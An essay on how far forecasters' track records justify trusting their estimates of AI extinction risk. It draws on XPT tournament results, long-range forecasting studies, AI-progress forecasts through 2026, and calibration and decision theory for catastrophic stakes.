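By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

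However, individual participants didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but they didn't beat the trend forecast.

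The two groups differed much more on AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
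| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four results gives about 0.002 for the experts and 0.00003 for the superforecasters. If the results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

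The results weren't independent, because faster progress in language models contributed to all of them. If we treat them as one surprise and use the typical ratio for a single result, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only about 2.8.

Suppose a reader initially trusts both groups equally and so puts the chance of AI extinction at 1.7%, halfway between their medians. If he treats the AI results as a full test of judgment about extinction, a factor of 2.8 raises his estimate to 2.3%, and a factor of 65 raises it to almost 3%. His estimate should rise less if he doubts that skill at predicting benchmark scores carries over to predicting extinction. These results alone couldn't take him above 3%, because that is the higher median.

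Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on some other subjects, which is consistent with the two groups being equally accurate overall. For example, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, almost twice the superforecasters' estimate, but the actual figure was 0.01 million tonnes.

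Narayanan and Kapoor gave more weight to the superforecasters' extinction estimate (0.38%) than to the experts' (3%) because generalists had predicted better than experts in past research. In this tournament, the superforecasters did not outperform the experts overall, and they did worse on AI questions. Preferring their extinction estimate therefore requires a different reason, such as the strength of their arguments.

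### No correlation with extinction estimates

The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. It then divided participants into four groups by accuracy and found no consistent link between a group's accuracy and its view of the risks. It concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

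But 169 people and 38 questions are too few to rule out a modest relationship. With 169 people, chance can easily produce a correlation anywhere between −0.15 and 0.15. If only the roughly 110 people who finished the tournament provided usable data, that range widens to about −0.19 to 0.19.

The accuracy scores are also noisy, which makes any real correlation look smaller. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill and the rest were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and extinction estimates would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which the institute could hardly have told apart from zero. The real share of luck is unknown, but it may well be large, because several questions depended on the same developments and nearly everyone gets a similar score on an unlikely event that doesn't happen.

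The institute had also chosen the superforecasters for their accuracy and the experts for their knowledge, and both groups did far better than the public. We therefore can't infer from a lack of correlation among these participants whether skilled forecasters in general judge extinction risk better than unskilled ones.

The two sides could also have similar scores because they made similar short-run forecasts, since people who give the same forecasts get the same score whatever happens. A commenter on the tournament's announcement quotes its finding that the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators.

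Karger and colleagues likewise found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They think this is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is a long way off. But many people who worry about AI expect AI systems to seem manageable until they are powerful enough to escape control, and someone who expects that would have no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024.

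A correlation of zero also can't show whether the estimates are accurate. If everyone's estimates were scattered around 1%, they might have no correlation with accuracy on other questions, whether the right probability was 1% or 40%. The XPT gives little reason to assign a higher *r*, the probability that a forecaster's record transfers, to people with low estimates than to people with high ones, or the reverse.

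Some people respond to this uncertainty by relying on their own estimates. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask*, looked for a combined forecast of existential risk that he could rely on and found the XPT's unconvincing. He says he trusts his own figures more and gives a 50% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, though he calls his numbers poorly thought out. He is right that good short-range forecasters may be poor at long-range forecasts, but he may be poor at them too.

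### Forecasts ten years or more ahead

Researchers know little about how forecasting accuracy holds up over decades. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser searched for evidence on forecasts of at least ten years. He reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, that he could learn little from past attempts. Many old forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a computer that does well only on IQ tests would count. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple method, such as extending a trend, to compare their results with.

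Muehlhauser also commissioned a study of several hundred long-range forecasts, but found its grading hard to use. For example, someone correctly predicted in 1975 which large antennas would be in use for deep-space communication in 1985. The graders marked this forecast as wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972.

He thought Philip Tetlock's research came closest to what he needed. The superforecasters' tournaments were too short-range to help much, but Tetlock's earlier project, which tested political experts, had longer horizons. The table shows its results, with scores converted to approximate percentages. "Short-term" means one or two years ahead, and "long-term" usually means three to five.

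| Forecasts | Typical gap between probability and frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

People often cite this project as evidence that expert accuracy falls towards chance within five years. Muehlhauser notes that the fall was smaller than he had assumed. The experts already did poorly on short-term questions, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

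Some of the project's 25-year forecasts became gradable in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 had made in 1997. The forecasters had judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997, which borders would change. These were the average Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better:

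| Forecaster or method | New nuclear powers | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Always predicting the average rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The nuclear experts did very well. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, an article about the same forecasts, adds that if we picked one country that became a nuclear power and one that didn't, the experts would have given the first a higher probability about 97% of the time. Comparing forecasts with the average rate of change was also a demanding test, because nobody could have known that rate in advance.

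This is evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. But experts did no better than non-experts on borders, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they strongly favoured the forecasters by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The 25-year nuclear results rest on only five "yes" answers, four of them for Pakistan and North Korea, which were each counted twice because the researchers had asked about them in both years.

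The study also provides little evidence about very small probabilities. Forecasters had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and 65% of their answers were 0%. The researchers looked for kinds of change that happened in roughly 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. Human extinction has never happened, so it could not have qualified.

### Records from quiet periods

The no-change algorithm's success in the XPT suggests that a forecaster may earn good scores for years just because she expects nothing dramatic to happen, and then fail badly when something does.

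Suppose ten kinds of upheaval all happen together in one decade out of 20 and never happen in the other 19. One forecaster gives each upheaval a 1% chance every decade, and another gives each a 5% chance. The 5% forecaster is right about the long-run frequency, but the 1% forecaster gets the better score in 19 decades out of 20. Anyone who chooses between them by score after one decade will usually choose the worse forecaster. Adding more questions about the same decade wouldn't help, since the upheavals happen together or not at all.

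In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Experts on nuclear proliferation gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. No one had done so by 2022, so the experts scored better. The researchers then calculated what the scores would have been after a nuclear war.

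| Course of events | Experts' logarithmic score | Others' logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war by 2022, as happened | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| Nuclear war between 2007 and 2022 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

A single war would have reversed the ranking without changing what anyone knew or how they reasoned in 1997. So would any catastrophe to which the best forecasters had given lower probabilities than everyone else.

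Defenders of the record can reply that most predicted upheavals don't happen, and that a forecaster deserves credit for not expecting them. In the study of new nuclear powers, 37 of the non-experts' 83 forecasts above 50% were wrong (45%), compared with 15 of the experts' 66 (23%). XPT participants expected rapid improvements in green technology that didn't come. Constantly expecting change is also a bad habit, and scores from quiet periods are a good way to detect it.

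The scores for nuclear war partly support this reply. If we consider only a war by 2007 and no war at all, the chance of war had to be above about 17% for the non-experts to have the better expected logarithmic score. Unless the danger was that high, the experts weren't simply lucky. But nobody knows how high it was, and one peaceful quarter of a century is weak evidence about it.

The reply works less well against people who give an upheaval a 10% chance. They expect nine out of ten such upheavals not to happen, so a list of predicted disasters that never came doesn't show that they were wrong. The reply works best against people who keep saying that disaster is likely by a certain date.

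"No change" can also mean different things in AI forecasts. Someone might assume that life in 2030 will be much like life today, or that AI will keep improving at its recent pace. Both assumptions are conservative in a sense, but they may not be compatible for long. A forecaster who built a good record by assuming political stability still has to decide which one to apply to AI.

### Forecasts of AI progress up to late 2026

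Forecasters outside the XPT also underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both expected much slower progress than occurred. In the second year, the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

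The Forecasting Research Institute now has a panel called LEAP that makes regular forecasts about AI. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared forecasts with results in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most over the previous 18 months. AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Here are some of his examples:

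| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

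Todd's forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most but still far too low. The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

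Todd selected these examples, and he had published an article in 2025 arguing that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in the conclusion. But his figures fit Steinhardt's results and the XPT's. Forecasters repeatedly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and a scored record is good at revealing repeated mistakes of this kind. It is reasonable to expect a typical superforecaster's next prediction about AI capabilities to be too slow as well, unless the forecaster has noticed the pattern and corrected for it.

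Forecasters were much better at predicting AI's effects on the economy. Todd says most of them, including him, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A track record based only on predictions of AI benchmark scores would leave out this success.

People who specialise in forecasting AI have also had to change their minds. The AI Futures Project is a research group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Its forecasters, who include Eli Lifland of Samotsvety, have published and graded many of their predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%. By this measure, the group had overestimated the speed of AI progress, which most other people had underestimated.

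Their forecasts then moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly and said they felt somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later, they made a much larger change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive forecast from August, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They now all think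 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

Other forecasters also shortened their timelines. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) lists several more people who shortened theirs in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, but adds that many sceptics remain.

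Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance should happen about once in 25 times, so one surprise doesn't discredit the AI Futures Project. METR's figure is also an estimate, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But the revision shows how quickly people with good records on AI can change their views. Anyone who adopted the project's August dates because of its record would have had to give them up by November.

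### From AI milestones to extinction

A record on AI milestones is more relevant to AI extinction than a record on elections, because extinction by AI requires very capable AI. How much more relevant it is depends on why a forecaster's extinction estimate is low or high. We can split the estimate into two factors:

P(AI extinction by 2100) = P(AI becomes capable enough by 2100) × P(extinction by 2100, if it does).

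Two imaginary forecasters, Anna and Ben, both put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median. Anna expects AI progress to be slow, while Ben thinks capable AI is likely but very unlikely to kill everyone. Both then learn that AI is progressing much faster than they thought, and raise their probability of capable AI to 95%.

| | Capable enough by 2100 | Extinction if it is | Estimate before | Estimate after |
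|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 3.8% | 0.38% | 3.6% |
| Ben | 76% | 0.5% | 0.38% | 0.48% |

A poor record on AI milestones undermines Anna's estimate but hardly affects Ben's. The disagreement among the XPT's participants seems to have been more like a disagreement with Ben than with Anna. A commenter on the tournament's announcement says the two sides argued mostly about whether to rely on specific reasoning about AI or on what has usually happened in the past, not about when powerful AI would arrive. If so, the superforecasters' mistakes about benchmarks weaken their 0.38% estimate less than they first appear to.

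However, Ben might also have to change the second factor. If powerful AI arrives in 2027 instead of 2060, companies and governments will have much less time to learn how to control it. Lifland and colleagues make this argument, saying AI companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals the companies intend. Another forecaster can accept Lifland and colleagues' dates and still disagree with them about this, because their record on the speed of progress doesn't test their views about what such a system would do.

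Forecasters' success on GDP and jobs has some bearing on the second factor. People who expected AI to score well on tests without quickly transforming the economy have so far been right, and they may also expect powerful AI to have less drastic effects than its abilities suggest. But companies can be slow to adopt a useful tool for reasons unrelated to its dangers. None of the resolved questions has shown whether people could regain control of an AI system that resisted, or whether losing control would kill everyone.

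More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Other questions cover the share of people in work and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services. The institute can then check whether people who forecast well over about eight years hold different views on extinction from those who did well over two or three.

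## Calibration and decisions when one outcome outweighs the rest

People usually consult forecasts to decide something, such as whether to carry an umbrella or how strictly to regulate AI. Calibrated forecasts help because they show how many events to expect, and so how much someone will gain or lose in total. This is very useful to a person who makes many decisions with similar stakes, but much less useful when one decision matters more than all the others combined.

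### Predicting the total

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) works out when acting on forecasts leads to good results. He calls any set of forecasts calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. Ten forecasts of 30% are calibrated if three of the events happen, and so is a pair of forecasts, one of 20% and one of 80%, if one of the two events happens.

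In his main example, someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She loses 3 units of utility, a measure of how much she values each outcome, if she gets wet. She loses 1 unit if she carries the umbrella on a dry day, and nothing otherwise. If the chance of rain is *p*, her expected loss is 1 − *p* with the umbrella and 3*p* without it, so she should carry it when *p* is above 25%.

Suppose she follows this rule for 200 days. The forecast is 10% on half of them and 60% on the other half, so she carries the umbrella only on the 60% days.

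1. She sorts the days by what she could lose. On the 10% days she loses 3 if it rains, and on the 60% days she loses 1 if it stays dry.
2. She adds up the forecasts in each group. They imply 10 wet days without the umbrella and 40 dry days with it.
3. She multiplies these numbers by the costs, which gives an expected loss of 10 × 3 + 40 × 1 = 70.
4. If the forecasts are calibrated within each group, there really will be 10 such wet days and 40 such dry ones, so she will lose exactly 70.

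She can't tell which days will be wet, but this doesn't matter because every soaking is equally bad for her. Höltgen proves more generally that if forecasts are calibrated within each group of events that matter equally to someone, the sum of their expected utilities equals the total utility they actually receive. She can also use the forecasts to compare rules. Always carrying the umbrella would give her a total loss of 130, and never carrying it would give her a total loss of 210.

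A forecaster's record usually groups forecasts by stated probability, while the theorem groups events by their stakes. This makes no difference in the umbrella example, because rain matters equally every day, but it can make a large difference when the stakes vary. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 accidents, of which 90 would cause a loss of 1 unit and ten would cause a loss of 100. Her forecasts predict, on average, nine small accidents and one large one, for a total loss of 109. If seven small accidents and three large ones happen, her 10% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the loss is 307.

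Foster and Hart's guarantee for people who act on calibrated forecasts holds only if their gains and losses are bounded. Other research also assumes bounded stakes. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) and *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) both measure the harm done by miscalibrated forecasts as the largest loss they could cause anyone whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. We can fit any finite stakes into that range by dividing them by a large enough number, but a serious loss may then look tiny. If the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000,000 units, an average loss of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale is 1,000 units per decision.

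### A thousand small decisions and a large one

Höltgen doesn't discuss extinction, but his theorem can be applied to it. If nothing else matters as much to someone as human extinction, extinction is the only event in its group. A forecast is then calibrated within the group only if it is 1 when extinction happens and 0 when it doesn't, so forecasts of 0.4% and 12% would both be miscalibrated whatever happened.

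Suppose a government faces 1,000 small dangers, each of which would cause 1 unit of harm, and one large danger that would cause 1,000,000 units. Forecasters agree that each small danger has a 10% chance of happening, but one gives the large danger a 0.4% chance and another gives it 12%.

| | Expected loss at 0.4% | Expected loss at 12% | Actual loss if the large danger passes | Actual loss if it happens |
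|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 small dangers | 100 | 100 | About 100 | About 100 |
| One large danger | 4,000 | 120,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Total | 4,100 | 120,100 | About 100 | About 1,000,100 |

Errors on the small dangers can cancel out. If half of the forecasts are five percentage points too high and half are five points too low, the total expected loss is still right. But nothing cancels an error on the large danger. If the right probability is 12%, the forecaster who says 0.4% understates the expected loss by 116,000 units, while all the small dangers together could cause a loss of at most 1,000.

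The closest case Höltgen considers is a patient choosing a breast cancer treatment. He thinks it is too much to hope for calibration on only a few decisions this serious. In the later version of his 2024 paper, he adds that good past calibration still gives some reason, perhaps a small one, to expect a low error on a single prediction. For extinction, this would be a reason to believe that it probably won't happen, which the forecasters who say 0.4% and those who say 12% already agree on.

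They disagree about how much to spend on preventing it. A precaution that would eliminate the large danger is worth buying if it costs less than the danger's probability multiplied by 1,000,000.

| Cost of the precaution | Worth buying above | Decision at 0.4% | Decision at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Buy | Buy |
| 50,000 | 5% | Don't buy | Buy |
| 200,000 | 20% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

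Only the decision about the precaution that costs 50,000 depends on which forecaster the government trusts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments look for policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader commented that the policies should also help if the risk is high. This is a reasonable addition, since a precaution worth taking at 0.4% may be far too weak at 12%.

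Real precautions rarely remove a danger completely. Another commenter pointed out that policymakers need to know how much an intervention would change the risk, and that they can't learn this from P(doom). In the example, a law that cut the risk from 12% to 11% would be worth 10,000 units, the same as one that cut it from 1.4% to 0.4%.

The higher the stakes, the lower the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people think extinction would be almost unimaginably bad because it would prevent all future lives. For someone with this view, a one-in-a-million chance could justify nearly the same measures as a 12% chance, so a forecaster's record would hardly affect the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes it rational to believe, because the reward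 would be infinite. But they accept that the probability matters under more ordinary assumptions. With billions of lives at stake, they say, a 1% risk would imply drastic measures, possibly including a halt to AI development.

### Pooling large risks

A defender of calibration can't use the approximate versions of Höltgen's theorem to put extinction in a larger group. These versions allow forecasts to be slightly miscalibrated or the stakes within a group to differ a little. If the stakes differ by at most δ and there are *d* forecasts, the error in the predicted total is at most δ × *d*. The stakes of the government's large danger and its small ones differ by almost 1,000,000, so with 1,001 forecasts the formula allows an error of about a billion, far more than everything the government could lose.

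A more sensible group would contain other catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. However, a group of rare events has to be large before its forecasts can be calibrated. If ten catastrophes each have a 1% chance of happening, the expected number is 0.1, but the actual number will be zero or at least one. If each would cause a loss of 1,000,000 units, the expected loss is 100,000, but the actual loss will be zero or at least 1,000,000. The group would need 100 such risks for the expected number of catastrophes to reach one, and even then there would be a 37% chance that none happened.

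Pooling can still reduce the effect of a forecaster's mistakes if she is too high on some risks and too low on others. With ten equally serious risks and independent errors, the error in her average estimate would typically be about 32% as large as her error on one risk. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 74%, and adding more risks could not bring it below about 71%. XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so their errors may well be correlated.

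The stakes are not independent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that arguments from long-run averages assume that each outcome is worth the same regardless of the others. To most people, winning $10 million at roulette isn't worth ten times as much as winning $1 million, because extra money matters less once they are rich. Extinction breaks the assumption more severely, because it can happen only once and would end the series of decisions the government hoped to average over.

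The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, whom Höltgen cites, thought instead that logic required people who face only a few trials to care about the whole community as well as their own fate. A patient could follow this advice by choosing the treatment that would save the most lives if everyone with her disease chose it. But extinction would happen to the whole community at once, so no one else's better luck could balance the loss.

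Höltgen suggests judging the rule behind a decision instead of the decision alone. A government might adopt the rule "act on the forecasts of people with good records", which would probably serve it well on the 1,000 small dangers. Or it might adopt the rule "act on those forecasts for ordinary dangers, but investigate further when the stakes are enormous". Both rules would have the same results on the small dangers, so success with those can't show which rule is better for the large one.

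### Choosing without a long run

Many philosophers think we should maximise expected utility even in decisions we will never repeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives career and marriage as examples of choices that people make at most a few times, so long-run averages seem irrelevant to them. The main alternative to the argument from long-run averages relies on coherence, and starts with rules for rational preferences, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Mathematicians have proved that if a person's preferences obey a full set of such rules, we can describe her as maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. The proofs do not use frequencies, so they also apply to a choice made only once.

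This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks expected utility makes no sense for one-off events. But it gives no reason to trust a particular forecaster, because it implies that two coherent people, one who estimates the risk at 0.4% and one at 12%, should each act on their own estimate.

The proofs also rely on assumptions that fit extinction poorly. The statistician Leonard Savage assumed that for every outcome there is an act that would produce it in all circumstances. Critics objected that, if total bliss for everyone is an outcome, some act would have to produce it even after a meteor had wiped out the human race. A later theorem by Ethan Bolker, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey used, avoids this assumption but does not identify a unique set of probabilities. The same preferences can fit two sets that differ on which of two events is more likely.

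Savage's approach nevertheless supports a reply to people who reject probabilities of extinction altogether. He defined which of two events a person thinks more likely by asking which one she would rather bet on. On this view, people reveal something about their probabilities whenever they choose, and officials who say that nobody can know the probability of extinction still have to choose whether to pay to reduce the risk. If the government in the example pays 1,000 units to remove the large danger but refuses to pay 50,000, it acts as if the probability is between 0.1% and 5%. If it refuses to pay even 1,000, it acts as if the probability is below 0.1%.

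This applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject existing estimates but advise governments not to restrict AI development, saying that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. The commenter who wanted policies to work at high risk levels also asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so uncertain. They can answer that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom for reasons it can't justify to them, whatever the probability. Someone could accept this argument about legitimacy and still think extinction is fairly likely. We can therefore infer a low probability from a government's refusal to pay only if the government is maximising expected utility and values the outcome as in the example.

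A government could also reasonably be more cautious than expected utility theory recommends. The encyclopedia's 2022 entry on rivals to the theory lists risk aversion, imprecise probabilities and unbounded value among its main challenges, and all three can arise in decisions about extinction. Höltgen suggests that risk aversion may make more sense for a few grave decisions than for many small ones, and he represents it with ranges of probabilities. For example, if the government puts the chance of the large danger between 0.4% and 12%, the expected loss is between 4,000 and 120,000 units, and the government can plan for the higher figure.

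A range such as 0.4% to 12% conveys uncertainty more honestly than a single number, but neither can be calibrated for one event. Under Höltgen's definition, the number of events that occur has to lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the higher ones. With only one possible event, that number is 0 or 1, and neither lies between 0.004 and 0.12. The only range certain to meet the definition is 0% to 100%, which gives no guidance.

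### Probability and confidence

Two people can give the same probability but have very different reasons for confidence in it. Political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, who studied the precision of forecasts, and Harvard economist Richard Zeckhauser argue in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2018) that people who make important decisions need to know both the probability and those reasons. They divide confidence into three parts.

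An estimate's basis in evidence is how much it depends on knowledge of the case rather than on the analyst's prior beliefs. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election because a rigorous study shows that the race is even, or because she hasn't studied it at all. The range of reasonable opinion is how far sensible people could disagree about the probability. During the search for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. Responsiveness to new information is how much the estimate might change after further study with the time and money available.

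Friedman and Zeckhauser use two decisions by American presidents to show why responsiveness matters. In 2007, intelligence analysts were almost certain that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme. George W. Bush decided not to attack it, partly because the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon and analysts could keep studying it. The evidence about bin Laden's compound was weaker, and analysts disagreed more. Barack Obama still ordered the raid in spring 2011, when analysts had run out of practical ways to learn more and the people inside might leave.

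Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether officials use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals descriptions of three decisions, including a hostage rescue in which the hostages had either a 60% or a 75% chance of being in the building, and varied what analysts said about each part of confidence. All three parts affected the officials' judgments. On a seven-point scale, average support for waiting was 5.32 when analysts disagreed and thought their view could change, and 4.31 when they mostly agreed and didn't expect to change their minds.

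Alexander's comparison of a fair coin with one biased in an unknown direction was meant to show that a probability doesn't need to convey how much information is behind it. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* makes the same point about very small probabilities. Alexander might give a 0.001% chance that vaccines cause autism and the same chance that drinking monkey blood does. Excellent studies support the first estimate, while his only grounds for the second are that nobody has ever suggested it and that it would be strange if it were true.

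Alexander is right that the answer is 50% for both coins, and Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that standard decision theory treats a well-supported probability like a poorly supported one. But how well a probability is supported matters when someone can learn more before deciding. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails. A bet at even odds on either coin gains nothing on average. If the bettor can watch one toss first, she still gains nothing on average with the fair coin, but she is certain to win with the trick coin.

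The same is true of precautions against a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 1,000,000 units, and a precaution that removes the risk costs 100,000. The expected loss is only 50,000, so the government should not buy the precaution. Now suppose research has a 10% chance of showing that the risk is really 50%, and would otherwise show that there is no risk. The government could then buy the precaution only if it was needed, which would reduce its expected cost to 10,000. It should be willing to pay up to 40,000 for the research if the answer would arrive in time, but nothing for research that could not change the 5% estimate.

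A scored record can show that a forecaster used the available evidence well on other questions, but not how much evidence exists about extinction. Scored records can also narrow the range of reasonable opinion by discrediting people who are often wrong, but they haven't narrowed it much for AI. Members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an outstanding record, gave chances of an AI takeover from 3% to 91.5%. If a record includes every revision and not just final scores, it also shows how strongly the forecaster has responded to news in the past.

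Narayanan and Kapoor think AI risk forecasts rest on weak evidence and that opinion about the risk varies widely. They don't judge the forecasts' responsiveness to new information, where the signs are mixed. Four months of debate in the XPT changed few minds, so a government would probably gain little by waiting for more debate of that kind. But new measurements of AI progress led the AI Futures Project to revise its timelines sharply within three months. Evidence about how very capable systems behave could change estimates of extinction risk just as much, but waiting for it makes sense only if it is likely to arrive before the danger does.

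## Checks on a forecast that do not need its outcome

Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction by 2100 a 20% chance and another gives it 0.4%. Human survival past 2100 is only about 1.25 times as probable under the lower forecast (0.996/0.8). If people are still alive in 2101, a reader who initially trusted both forecasters equally should favour the lower one by just 55% to 45%. Extinction would be much stronger evidence, since it is 50 times as probable under the higher forecast (0.2/0.004), but no one would be alive to use it.

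Survival to an earlier date is even weaker evidence. If the first forecaster gives a 2% chance of extinction by 2035 and the second gives a 0.04% chance, survival until then favours the second by a factor of 1.02.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a forecast without knowing its outcome, and four of these apply to extinction estimates. None can settle whether 20% or 0.4% is right, but each bears on a premise of the argument for trusting an estimate because of the forecaster's record: that the record is calibrated, that the new estimate comes from the same process of judgment, or that the process works as well on this kind of question.

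### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. The organisers recruit people with excellent forecasting records and divide them at random into two teams that can't communicate.
2. They ask a question that nobody can grade for decades, such as the chance of an engineered pandemic within 25 years.
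3. Members of each team share information and argue about the answer.
4. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median, and wins a larger prize the closer she gets to it.

Forecasters learn their scores within days. Scott Alexander explains in *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that if all the teams expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to agree on without talking.

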